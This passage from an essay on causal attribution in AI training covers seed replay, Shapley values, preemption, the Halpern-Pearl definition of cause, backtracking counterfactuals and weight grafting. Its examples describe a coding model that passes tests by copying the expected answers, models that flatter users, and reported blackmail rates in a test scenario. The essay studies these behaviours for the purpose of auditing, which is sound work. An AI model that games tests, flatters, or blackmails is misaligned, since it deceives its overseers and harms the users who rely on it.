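The bounds depend on treating both outcomes for a seed as facts, even though an ordinary experiment reveals only one. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objected to treating patients' outcomes this way, because nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Nobody can therefore check assumptions about how the two outcomes are related, even though the conclusions may depend on them. Dawid argued that predicting the effects of a treatment doesn't require such assumptions. A company can use p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> to decide whether to keep the warmth reward, and the decision will be the same whichever of the two sets of paired results is correct.

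Dawid also found it fatalistic to suppose that each patient has a fixed response to each treatment. Pearl replied that the response is fixed only once all the conditions that affect the patient are fixed, including those that arise after the treatment, so it needn't be determined by who the patient is.

Pearl also argued that claims about individual causation can be tested. If aspirin really cured someone's headache, we should expect it to help that person again, and repeated trials can check whether people who recovered after taking it once benefit more than average the next time. This test assumes that the person stays the same between headaches. Dawid could reply that the next headache is a different case, and he and Musio later say that responses typically vary from one occasion to another. They accept that attribution needs counterfactuals, but think the range between the bounds is the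 proper answer without further information.

### Does replaying the seed reveal the other outcome?

Dawid's objection does not seem to apply to a training run, because the company can train a twin of the released model with the same seed but without the reward. If the twin stays under the 10% line, the reward made the difference. If the company does this for ten seeds, it can count how many fall into each of the four groups, so it doesn't need the bounds. A trial with 20 patients could not provide the counts that the company would get from these 20 models.

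*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) makes the same case for computer simulations of epidemics. A researcher can simulate an epidemic with and without a vaccine and see which infections the vaccine prevented. But the paper also shows that using the same seed for both runs often fails to keep the randomness the same.

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs one. Suppose the program uses the first number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease. If they do, it uses the second to choose their incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, there is no incubation time to choose, so the program uses the second number for person 2 instead. Person 2 might then escape infection only because the program used a different number, although the vaccine did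 nothing for them.

The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning. If a program takes all its random numbers from one sequence and a warmth reward lengthens a reply from 50 tokens to 60, every later reply gets different numbers. Even a reward multiplied by zero might shift the sequence if its code uses random numbers. A team can check for this by comparing a run with the reward multiplied by zero to a run without the reward code. If the resulting models differ, the replay isn't holding the randomness fixed. Even if they are identical, the replay may still fail to do so once a nonzero reward changes the replies.

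Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event that uses it. In training, the label might be the step, the prompt and the position of the token. Extra tokens in one reply would then not change the random numbers for other replies. But someone has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. In one of their examples, a patient's appointment is with different health workers in the two simulations. The modeller could attach the random number to the appointment or to the pair of people, and that choice could determine whether the patient is infected.

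This problem comes up constantly in training, because once two models begin to diverge, they write different replies. The twentieth token in each reply then follows different words, so it's unclear what we hold fixed by giving both tokens the same random number. Two programs could implement the same recipe and produce flattering models equally often, but give the released model different twins. One twin might agree with 8% of false claims and the other with 12%.

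A defender of replay could answer that the company used one particular program, and there is a fact about what that program would have produced without the reward. This is true if "without the reward" specifies which lines of code to change. But whether the reward "caused" the behaviour then depends on an accident of programming, such as whether a function used up a random number, and few auditors would want their conclusion to depend on that.

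These problems don't bias average effects, because each group's models are still trained with that group's recipe. Pairing can make the estimate of the average effect more precise. If the correlation between paired behaviour rates is 0.8 and both groups have the same spread, a team needs only a fifth as many runs as it would with unrelated seeds. If the randomness is badly misaligned, pairing may not help, or may make the estimate less precise.

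### What paired seeds can tell us about one model

Pairs also show how well one run's rate predicts its twin's. In the earlier invented example, the average rate is 13.5% with the reward and 8.5% without it, the standard deviation across seeds is 2.8 points, and the released model's rate is 13%. If paired rates follow a joint bell curve, their correlation determines what to expect of the released model's twin.

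| Correlation between paired rates | Expected rate of the twin | Probability that the twin stays under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 8.25% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 8.1% | 87% |
| 1 | 8% | 100% |

If the correlation is 1, the reward adds five points to every model, so it was necessary for exactly those models with rates between 10% and 15%. If the correlation is 0, the released model's rate doesn't help predict what its rate would have been without the reward, and replaying its seed amounts to training one more model without the reward. Ten pairs give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If their correlation is 0.8, the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.95.

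The company could train 20 copies without the reward instead of relying on a single replay, starting each from the checkpoint it saved just before reinforcement learning and using fresh random numbers. Suppose 18 of them stay under 10%. The probability that the reward was necessary is then about 0.9 under what Dawid and Musio call a *stochastic causal model*, in which the actual and imagined cases share some circumstances but have separate random noise. This estimate doesn't depend on how the program matches random numbers to events.

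The figure depends on which checkpoint the company starts from. If it starts from the base model and repeats the fine-tuning too, perhaps only 14 of the 20 copies will stay under 10%, which gives 0.7. Dawid and Musio call the choice of shared circumstances "a matter of imagination rather than science". They discuss lawsuits in which American states sued tobacco companies for the healthcare costs that resulted from hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, smokers might have lived longer and cost more to care for. The states' claim makes sense only if we imagine smokers who are healthier but live no longer than they actually did.

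The company's choice to start from the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning is easier to defend. The reward entered training after that checkpoint, so it can't have affected anything earlier. Starting there keeps as much as possible of the released model's actual history, as Lewis's account requires. Starting from the base model discards the fine-tuning this model had, so the test gives less evidence about this model and more about its training recipe.

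## Can a training change be a cause if removing it makes no difference?

If a developer retrains a model without some change and the behaviour disappears, the change counts as a cause under the but-for test. The result is harder to interpret when the behaviour stays. The change may have done nothing, or something else in training may have been able to produce the behaviour without it.

### Two sources that are each enough

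Suppose another chatbot team buys fine-tuning data from two suppliers. One sells forum conversations and the other sells call-centre transcripts. Both sets contain many replies that give way to a mistaken user. The team trains many models on each combination of the two sets and measures how often the models agree with false claims.

| Data | Average behaviour rate |
|---|---|
| Neither set | 4% |
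| Forum only | 13% |
| Call-centre only | 13% |
| Both sets | 13% |

Removing either the forum data or the call-centre data from the full mixture changes the rate by 13 − 13 = 0 points. A team that ran only these two *leave-one-out* tests might conclude that neither supplier's data caused the behaviour. But removing both sets lowers the rate by 9 points. This is *overdetermination*, in which an effect has two or more causes, each enough to produce it.

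The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides the 9 points between the two sources. To calculate it, we add the sources one at a time, note how much each raises the rate, and average over all possible orders. The forum data adds 9 points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its value is ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5 points. The call-centre data also gets 4.5 points.

This is a sensible way to divide an effect among its possible sources. The shares add up to the total effect, and sources that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares. But the shares don't show whether either source caused the behaviour, because very different results can give the same shares.

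| | Either is enough | Effects add up | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| One set, whichever it is | 13% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Both sets | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Shapley value of each | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Interaction | −9 | 0 | +9 |

The *interaction* is the effect of both sets together minus the sum of their separate effects. It's negative when the sources are redundant and positive when they work only in combination, so it distinguishes these two cases, which the Shapley value does not. Shapley values also depend on how the sources are counted. If the call-centre supplier delivers its transcripts in two files, each enough by itself, there are three sources, and the forum data's share falls from 4.5 points to 3 even though the training data hasn't changed.

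Exact Shapley values require results for every combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment with eight groups of training facts, two of which taught the same relation. The researchers measured all 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations for each seed, so they could check estimates that required less computation against exact Shapley values and interactions. This was feasible because the learner was a set of small probability tables, not a neural network. Twenty groups would have over a million combinations.

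### Redundancy in real training data

Large training sets contain many near-copies, so the suppliers' problem is common. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that removing one example takes away only the information that no other example supplies. Adding up single effects can therefore understate or overstate the joint effect. In the suppliers' case, the true joint effect is 9, but the two leave-one-out effects add up to 0, and the effects of adding each set alone add up to 18.

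Many methods that estimate the influence of data without retraining add up scores for single examples. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), this over-counts near-duplicates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) compares several such methods with retraining without whole groups of examples, on six pairings of a data set and a model. An estimator that allows for interactions between examples ranked the groups' effects substantially better than earlier estimators did. The estimator's developers ran the comparison themselves, but it suggests that interactions in ordinary data are large enough to matter.

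Measuring the effects of removals directly takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,024 text sequences and tested the removal of 50 of them, one at a time. It trained one full model and 50 reduced ones with each of 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Testing every pair of those 50 sequences in the same way would take another 61,250 runs.

Some experiments have removed every suspected source at once. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers collected passages that a language model could complete word for word. They deleted every stretch of training text that shared a run of *n* consecutive tokens with one of those passages, then pretrained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the passages.

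*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The researchers took 1,000 memorised sequences and replaced all training text that contained exact copies. Given the first 25 tokens, the retrained model still produced the next 25 for more than 60% of the sequences, compared with about 40% in the earlier study. For those sequences, the exact copies weren't necessary. The model may have learned the text from near-copies, since some of the sequences were boilerplate, or the text may have been predictable enough to work out. Both experiments measure recall of text, so they don't show how often a habit like flattery has a backup source.

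Facts can have backups too, as Nadkarni and colleagues found when models learned many facts without the documents that mentioned both terms.

### One environment teaches first

In reinforcement learning, an *environment* is a set of tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts. Suppose a team trains a coding model for 500 steps in one environment and then 500 in another. Both have a flaw that lets the model pass the tests by copying the expected answers into its code. The model learns this trick in the first environment, and the released model uses it on 60% of tasks. Without the first environment, it would have learned the trick after about 300 steps in the second. Without the second, it would have kept the trick it had learned in the first.

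Leave-one-out tests and Shapley values give the same pattern of results here as for the two suppliers. But in this case, the model had already learned the trick from the first environment when it reached the second. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. Comparing models trained on different combinations of the data can't distinguish this case from the suppliers, but a checkpoint from step 500 can, because that model already uses the trick on 60% of tasks.

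Lewis's chains of dependence deal well with preemption if something stops the backup early. Suppose the team runs the second environment only if the model fails a coding exam at step 500. The model passes by using the trick, so the team moves on to writing tasks. The chain then goes through a checkpoint at step 600:

1. Without the first environment, the model would have lacked the trick at step 600. It would have failed the exam and entered the second environment, but 100 steps there are too few to learn the trick.
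2. If the model had lacked the trick at step 600, the released model would have lacked it too, because the team had already skipped the second environment.

Lewis excludes reasoning backwards, so when we evaluate the second link, we can't infer that a model that lacks the trick at step 600 would have failed the exam at step 500. To test this link, the team could replace the weights at step 600 with those of a model that lacks the trick, then finish the training on writing tasks.

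There is no such chain if both environments run. If the model had lacked the trick at step 500, the second environment would have taught it by about step 800, so the released model's behaviour doesn't depend on that checkpoint. This resembles *late preemption*, where nothing stops the backup until the effect has happened. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, or on her rock at any point in its flight, so Lewis's chain can't connect the throw to the shattering.

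Lewis's chain can still be repaired for a trained habit, because the habit lasts, whereas a bottle shatters only once. A model without the trick at step 500 would still lack it at step 510, because ten steps are too few to learn it. The same is true from step 510 to 520, and so on to step 1,000, so fifty short links connect the checkpoint at step 500 to the finished model. Each link assumes that the model we imagine has no trace of the trick, because a model that had almost learned it might pick it up within ten steps.

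### Is a cause of a cause always a cause?

The fifty-link chain shows that the first environment caused the behaviour only if causation is *transitive*, meaning that if *c* causes *d* and *d* causes *e*, then *c* causes *e*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to be able to walk on, but it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on.

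Training can have the same structure. Suppose flattering conversations get into a data set by mistake. The team notices and adds a corrective training stage, and the released model is honest. The flattering data caused the corrective stage, and the corrective stage caused the honesty, since without it the model would have flattered users. By transitivity, the flattering data caused the honesty.

Lewis accepted conclusions like this, and thought they sound wrong because we confuse what generally happens with what happened in one case. Boulders usually stop hikers, but this one set off the events that kept the hiker walking. His view may be defensible as philosophy, but an auditor who reported that flattering data had caused a model's honesty would badly mislead most readers.

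Lewis also tried two approaches that rely less on chains of dependence. One compares the actual process with an identical process that has no backup. For the coding model, the comparison is a run with only the first environment. In that run, the trick depends on the first environment. With the same seed, the first 500 steps are identical to the released model's, but the later steps differ, so the two processes match only in part.

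His other approach, from 2000, is to check whether changing *when* or *how* the cause happened would change when or how the effect happened. A team could change the flaw in the first environment so that a different trick earns the reward, such as ending the program before the tests run. If the released model then uses the new trick, and a similar change to the second environment makes no difference, this is good evidence that the first environment taught the behaviour. The weakness of this approach is that it counts too many things as causes, possibly even a comma moved early in training. Rain in December may delay a forest fire from January to February, but few people would say that the rain caused the fire.

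### Holding the facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined an *actual cause* using structural models, first in 2001 and again in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition to three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the cause, the effect doesn't happen.
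3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Let E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the first and second environments reward the trick. Let L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the model newly learns the trick there, and T be 1 if the released model has it. The equations are

L<sub>1</sub> := E<sub>1</sub>

L<sub>2</sub> := E<sub>2</sub> and not L<sub>1</sub>

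T := L<sub>1</sub> or L<sub>2</sub>

In the actual run, E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>, L<sub>1</sub> and T are all 1, and L<sub>2</sub> is 0. The first condition holds because the first environment rewarded the trick and the released model has it. The second holds because, with L<sub>2</sub> held at 0, setting E<sub>1</sub> to 0 makes L<sub>1</sub> and T both 0, so the trick disappears. The third holds because E<sub>1</sub> is a single variable. The first environment is therefore an actual cause.

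The second environment is not a cause. If we set E<sub>2</sub> to 0, L<sub>1</sub> and T are both still 1, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The definition gives the right answer in the late case without a chain of fifty links. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) describe a cause like the first environment as a but-for cause conditional on some fact that is actually true, here that the model didn't newly learn the trick in the second environment.

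Someone has to establish that fact, and real training may be less clear-cut. Without the second environment, later training might have worn the trick away, as it did with most of the pianist passage's advantage in Speck and Shepard's experiment. In that case, the second environment was also a cause of the released model's behaviour, because it maintained the trick. The team can check by continuing training from step 500 with the flaw in the second environment repaired. If the trick survives, the second environment probably wasn't needed to maintain it.

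The definition also gives the right result in the case with the corrective stage. The model would have been honest without the flattering data, whether or not we hold the corrective stage in place, so the flattering data is not a cause of its honesty.

If lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down a forest, the fire is overdetermined. Halpern's answer is that neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is *part of a cause*. The same is true of the suppliers' two data sets. On the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each would be a cause by itself, because those definitions let us suppose that the other was absent. Lewis thought that cases of this kind don't produce clear enough judgements to test a theory.

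Halpern also describes two companies that pollute a river and kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kg and company B dumps 60 kg. Whether each company is a cause depends on how much is enough to kill the fish. The last column adds the Shapley shares for comparison.

| Enough to kill the fish | Cause on Halpern's 2015 definition | Shapley shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company | ½ and ½ |
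| 80 kg | Company A only | 1 and 0 |
| 50 kg | Only the two together | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley shares are the same at 50 kg and 120 kg, but the definition treats the two cases differently. At 80 kg, B's pollution makes no difference, although Halpern notes that B would typically still be considered a contributing cause in law. Flattering conversations from two suppliers could combine similarly if a model learns to flatter only after training on a certain number of them.

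These results depend on which variables we include. If we leave out L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> and write only T := E<sub>1</sub> or E<sub>2</sub>, the coding model's two environments are represented in the same way as the lightning and the match. Christopher Hitchcock has proposed that a causal model should include enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation. But that structure is presumably causal, so we need to know a good deal about what caused what before we can apply the definition.

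Even with suitable variables, the definition can give answers that seem wrong. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival. But without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. Similarly, a team might add a warmth reward only because it has already added enough honesty data to cancel the reward's effect. By this definition, the honesty data caused the model to stay under the 10% line, although the model would have stayed under it without either the data or the reward.

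Halpern had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that structural equations alone don't determine what causes what, so he added information about what normally happens. An assassin who adds poison without the antidote is abnormal in this story, so we can disregard that possibility. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer object that there may be no clear notion of "normal". The notion is no clearer in training, where a flawed environment may be statistically common and still violate the team's own standards.

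### Causes that make their effects less likely

An overdetermining cause may leave the probability of its effect unchanged, but some causes appear to lower it. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a model that flatters users. A team adds examples in which the assistant praises the user and then corrects their mistake, and the share falls to 20%. With a few seeds, the model learns to praise but not to correct, and flatters users when it otherwise wouldn't have. The new examples caused the flattery in those models, even though they made it less likely across runs. Retraining with the same seed but without the new examples can reveal this, if the other sources of randomness are also held fixed.

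Philosophers who define a cause as something that raises the chance of its effect need another answer. In their standard example, a golf ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it away, but it hits a tree and bounces in. The kick made a hole-in-one less likely. In *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, Beebee (1998) says philosophers cannot agree on whether causes must raise the chances of their effects.

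Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* considers a golfer whose badly sliced shot bounces off a tree and into the hole, and argues that causal claims are relative to an alternative. The slice raised the probability of a hole-in-one compared with not swinging, but lowered it compared with a clean shot. Similarly, if plain corrections would have produced flattering models in 10% of runs, the praising corrections raised the probability of a flattering model compared with plain corrections, but lowered it compared with no new examples.

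*The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Chance Raising* (Dowe, 1999) gives a harder case from physics. An atom of lead-210 almost always decays to bismuth-210, which has a probability of 5.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup> of becoming thallium-206. With a probability of 1.8 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, the lead instead decays to mercury-206, which always becomes thallium-206. The initial probability of thallium is therefore about 5.18 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The decay to bismuth lowers it to 5.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, but if the atom then becomes thallium, the decay to bismuth was surely a cause.

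A chain of dependence through the bismuth atom solves the ordinary case, because the atom depends on the first decay and the thallium depends on the atom. Dowe then imagines that time comes in discrete instants and the bismuth decays at the next one, which leaves no moment for an intermediate event.

An event that makes an outcome less likely isn't always a cause of that outcome when it occurs. If a gardener sprays a plant with a weedkiller that kills nine plants in ten and the plant survives, the spray didn't cause its survival. *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* uses this pair of cases to show that events with the same probabilistic structure can differ in what caused what.

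Dowe argues that the decay to bismuth opens one path to thallium and closes a more reliable one. He proposes comparing chances along the path that the process actually took. Along the bismuth path, the chance of thallium is 5.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup> with the decay and zero without it, so the decay raises the chance. Dowe offers this proposal on behalf of philosophers who explain causation partly by chances. He doesn't accept it himself, because he thinks that causation explains chance and not the reverse. A team can investigate paths in training with a suitable control, such as removing only the praise from the new examples to see whether the flattery came from it.

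The opposite problem is that an event can raise the probability of an effect without causing it. In another of Hitchcock's examples, two gunmen shoot at a vase, each with a 50% chance of shattering it. The second gunman's shot raises the probability that the vase will shatter from 50% to 75%, but it misses, and the first gunman's shot shatters the vase.

One reply is to measure the probability of shattering later, when the second bullet is certain to miss and no longer affects it. Another is to describe the effect more precisely, since the vase may have broken in a way that only the first bullet could have produced. Hitchcock finds neither fully convincing. The second bullet might keep a tiny chance of hitting until the end, and it might slightly raise the probability of even that precise pattern of breakage. We don't need to check either possibility to know that the second bullet didn't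 shatter the vase.

He contrasts the gunmen with two people pulling on a rope. Each alone has a 50% chance of breaking it, and together they have a 75% chance. If the rope breaks, it makes no sense to ask whose pull really broke it. The probabilities are the same as for the gunmen, but here both people contributed to a single pull. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) uses a range of such cases to argue that philosophers shouldn't expect to find just one causal relation.

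Training can resemble either example. If two environments reward different tricks and the released model uses only one trick, the environment that rewarded the other is like the gunman who missed, even if it made cheating of some kind more likely. But when examples from two sources share a batch, training combines their gradients into one adjustment to the weights. If both sources reinforce the same habit, they are like the people pulling on the rope, and there may be no further fact about which one caused it.

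## Can one reason back from a behaviour to the training that produced it?

An auditor usually starts from the behaviour. The company's released model agrees with 13% of false claims, and the auditor wants to know what would have had to be different for the rate to stay under 10%. Three answers fit the invented equation B := 4.5 + 4D + 5R + U. The rate would have been 8% without the warmth reward, 9% without the new data, and under 10% with both if the seed had contributed less than −3.5 points instead of −0.5.

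This reasoning uses a *backtracking counterfactual*, in which one supposes that something is true, keeps the causal laws the same, and changes earlier conditions to make it true.

### Why tests of causation exclude backtracking

Suppose the warmth reward makes a model use more exclamation marks and agree with more false claims, but the exclamation marks have no effect on the agreement. An auditor might reason that if the model had used few exclamation marks, its developer can't have rewarded warmth, so the model would have agreed less often. A but-for test that allowed this reasoning would wrongly count the exclamation marks as a cause of the agreement. Both are effects of the reward, just as a falling barometer and a storm are both effects of a drop in air pressure.

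Backtracking would also make effects count as causes. If the model had rarely agreed with false claims, the auditor could infer that there had been no reward, so the agreement would count as a cause of the reward.

Lewis's small miracle avoids both results by removing the exclamation marks just before they would have appeared and leaving the reward in place. The model then agrees as often as before, so the exclamation marks are not a cause. A developer can imitate the miracle with a filter that deletes exclamation marks from the replies. It may still be reasonable to infer the reward from the punctuation, but that inference doesn't show that one caused the other.

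### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Von Kügelgen and colleagues defined backtracking counterfactuals precisely within structural causal models. In their definition, the background conditions may change, preferably as little as possible, but all the equations stay the same.

They return to the equations X := U<sub>X</sub>, Y := X + U<sub>Y</sub> and Z := X + Y + U<sub>Z</sub>. The observations are again X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values are 1, 1 and −1, and the supposition is again that Y had been 3. Setting Y to 3 by intervention gave Z = 3. Backtracking keeps the equation for Y, so X and U<sub>Y</sub> must add up to 3, which they can do in infinitely many ways.

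| How Y comes to be 3 | X | U<sub>Y</sub> | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on Y | 1 | 1 (overridden) | 3 |
| Only U<sub>Y</sub> changes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X and U<sub>Y</sub> change equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Only X changes | 2 | 1 | 4 |

We can read X as training (say, the strength of a warmth reward), Y as a trait in the weights, such as a readiness to agree, and Z as the model's later behaviour. U<sub>Y</sub> is then the seed's contribution to the trait. A stronger trait could have come from a stronger reward, a different seed, or both. Which of these we assume affects the behaviour we predict, because X influences Z directly as well as through Y. For instance, a warmth reward might also shorten replies, leaving less room for corrections.

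To get a single answer, someone has to say which changes to the past are more plausible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues express this as a *backtracking conditional*, P<sub>B</sub>(U* | U), which gives the probability of each alternative set of background values U* when the actual values are U. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Cross-world abduction: use both the actual observations and the supposed fact to update the joint probabilities of U and U*.
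2. Marginalisation: sum over U to get the probabilities of U* alone.
3. Prediction: put U* into the unchanged equations.

If each background value follows a bell curve centred on its actual value, the expected value of Z is 3 + r/(1 + r), where r is the variance for U<sub>X</sub> divided by the variance for U<sub>Y</sub>. When the variances are equal, r is 1 and the expected value is 3.5. It approaches 3 if training hardly varies and 4 if seeds hardly vary. The answer therefore depends on how variable we assume each part of the past was, which we don't learn from observing the model.

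One can ignore what actually happened and use how often each background condition usually occurs. Suppose the company uses the new data in 95% of its training runs and the warmth reward in 95%, independently, and variation between seeds has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The invented equation then gives the make-up of the runs that stay under 10%.

| Training of the runs under 10% | Share of those runs |
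|---|---|
| New data and reward, with a favourable seed | 60% |
| New data without the reward | 21% |
| Reward without the new data | 17% |
| Neither | 2% |

If the released model had stayed under 10%, this method's most likely explanation would have been a different seed. Yet removing the reward from runs with the new data cuts the share of models above 10% from 89% to 30%. The reward has a large effect but is rarely absent, so its absence explains few of the models that stayed under 10%. An auditor who assumed that the most probable difference in the past was also the most important cause would blame the seed rather than the reward.

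Auditors from outside the company may not know the actual training either. If they know only that Y = 2 in the example above, their best estimate of X is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If they also learn that Z = 2, the estimate changes to 0.67 and the standard deviation falls only to 0.58. Many training histories remain compatible with both the trait and the behaviour, even though the auditors in this example know every equation exactly, which no one does for a language model.

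### Causal structure that backtracking can't detect

The answer to a backtracking counterfactual depends only on how the background conditions determine the final values, not on the causal route between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate this with three causal models of X and Y. In the first, U sets X and X sets Y; in the second, U sets Y and Y sets X; in the third, U sets both separately. X and Y equal U in all three, so every backtracking counterfactual has the same answer in each model.

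Suppose X is a model's warm tone and Y is its agreement with false claims. Making the tone less warm would reduce the agreement if X sets Y, but not if U sets both. This difference matters a great deal to a developer, who can tell the two cases apart only by intervening on the tone. The philosopher Julian Reiss noticed the same limitation in historical explanations, which he thinks rely on backtracking.

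The limitation also means that backtracking requires less knowledge. Evaluating an interventional counterfactual requires knowing the individual laws, while evaluating a backtracking one requires knowing only how background conditions relate to outcomes.

James Woodward, another philosopher, accepts both kinds of counterfactual. He holds that backtracking is right for asking how the past would have had to differ and is important in diagnosis, but that questions about whether one thing causes another call for the interventional kind. "The two kinds of counterfactuals are just different," he writes in a passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote. Psychologists have found that people backtrack more when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly don't when asked about its effects. The wording of an audit question could therefore affect which kind of answer people give.

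Halpern and Pass show that a definition of causation that allows backtracking can misidentify causes. In the earlier example, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Suppose a shared background condition determines whether each of them throws, and in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't either. The bottle survives in that world, so the definition wrongly counts Billy's throw as a cause of the shattering.

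The coding model that learned its trick in the first of two flawed environments could give the same result. If both environments came from one careless supplier, an auditor might reason that without the second environment, the team wouldn't have used that supplier, so the first would have been missing too. The second environment would then count as a cause of the trick. Halpern and Pass can prevent this backtracking by holding the background conditions at their actual values, or allow part of it by holding only some of them. They find this flexibility useful because people do backtrack when they judge causes. In an audit, though, an auditor who lets something else vary along with the suspected cause may credit that cause with the other thing's effects.

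### Can an edit to the weights replace different training?

Editing a large model is less expensive than retraining it, but an edit that reproduces a trait perfectly may not reproduce the behaviour of a model that got the trait from training. In the example with X, Y and Z, setting the trait Y to 3 directly gives Z = 3. Training the model with X = 2 and the same background values also gives Y = 3, but Z = 4.

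In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied how close such an edit can come. They used synthetic documents written to portray a world where some false claim is true or a model has some odd habit. To learn how these documents would have affected the model during pretraining, a developer would have to add them near the end of pretraining and repeat all the later stages. Researchers usually take a shortcut and train the finished assistant on them, which Nutter and colleagues call *native* training.

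Their alternative is *grafting*. They train the base model on the documents, record how its weights changed, and add that change Δ to the weights of the finished assistant. The result is

θ<sub>post</sub> + Δ = θ<sub>base</sub> + Δ + (θ<sub>post</sub> − θ<sub>base</sub>),

where θ<sub>base</sub> and θ<sub>post</sub> are the weights before and after the later stages. The equation treats those stages as a fixed step that would have been the same whether or not the base model had seen the documents. Whether that is nearly true is an empirical question.

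Grafting did much less collateral damage than native training. The researchers gave two models, with 14 and 70 billion parameters, four odd habits each, such as promoting themselves. They measured belief in various entities by how much probability a model gave to "real" over "fictional". The unmodified 14-billion-parameter model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% probability of being real. This rose to 53% after native training on unrelated documents, but only to 18% after grafting. For one habit, the researchers repeated the training with three seeds. Each time, grafting preserved between 37 and 44 percentage points more of the gap between real and made-up entities, an advantage much larger than the variation between those seeds.

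The graft may have done less damage only because it taught less. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it produced the habits more weakly, scoring 42.5 out of 100 compared with 74.6 for native training. To test this explanation, Nutter and colleagues taught the smaller model five false facts and stopped native training early, once it had instilled them about as strongly as the graft. A measure of how consistently the model stated its preferences still fell less with the graft, from 65.3 to 60.1, than with native training, which lowered it to 33.1.

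These results favour grafting over native training, but they don't show that a grafted model resembles one trained on the documents earlier. To test this, the researchers added documents about a model that cares for animals to the late pretraining of a 14-billion-parameter model, then trained it to follow instructions. In a control, they replaced each document with ordinary text of the same length. The table gives averages over two seeds.

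| | Control | Documents in late pretraining | Graft | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the habit (0–100) | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82% | 92% | 65% | 3% |
| Consistency of preferences | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

On mathematics and consistency, the graft came closer than native training to the results of putting the documents in late pretraining, but on the habit itself it was further away. Documents in late pretraining raised expression of the habit by 17 points and the graft raised it by 43, so a developer who used the graft as an estimate would have overstated the effect by a factor of two and a half. The later training in this experiment used only 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial model gets.

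A bigger discrepancy appeared in Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. Another team had already trained one version on documents about the values the model should have, and a control version on ordinary text alone. Nutter and colleagues took the difference between the two versions' weights and added it to the control after the control's later training. They then tested how often each model chose blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it.

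| Blackmail rate | Control | Documents in training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Before supervised fine-tuning, the documents had reduced the rate from 19% to 0%. Later training evidently removed most of that benefit, but it did not affect the graft, which was added afterwards. Including the documents in training lowered the final rate by 12.5 points, whereas the graft gave an estimated drop of nearly 45 points. The graft correctly predicted the direction of the effect, which is what the researchers recommend using it for. Each rate comes from 400 answers, so the actual difference of 5.5 points after supervised fine-tuning could be due to chance.

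The strength of a graft also affects the conclusion. Nutter and colleagues trained models on bad medical or risky financial advice, which can make them broadly misaligned. After native training on these conversations, the models gave misaligned answers to 15% and 17% of unrelated questions respectively, averaged over three seeds. With the graft, the rates were 0.13% and 0%. When the researchers multiplied the weight change by 3 for the medical data and by 2.5 for the financial data, the rates rose to 15.8% and 12.2%. They take this as evidence that the base model already has what it needs to generalise in this way. But an auditor who didn't know the native result would have no reason to choose a multiplier of 3 over 1, and would reach opposite conclusions about the data depending on the choice.

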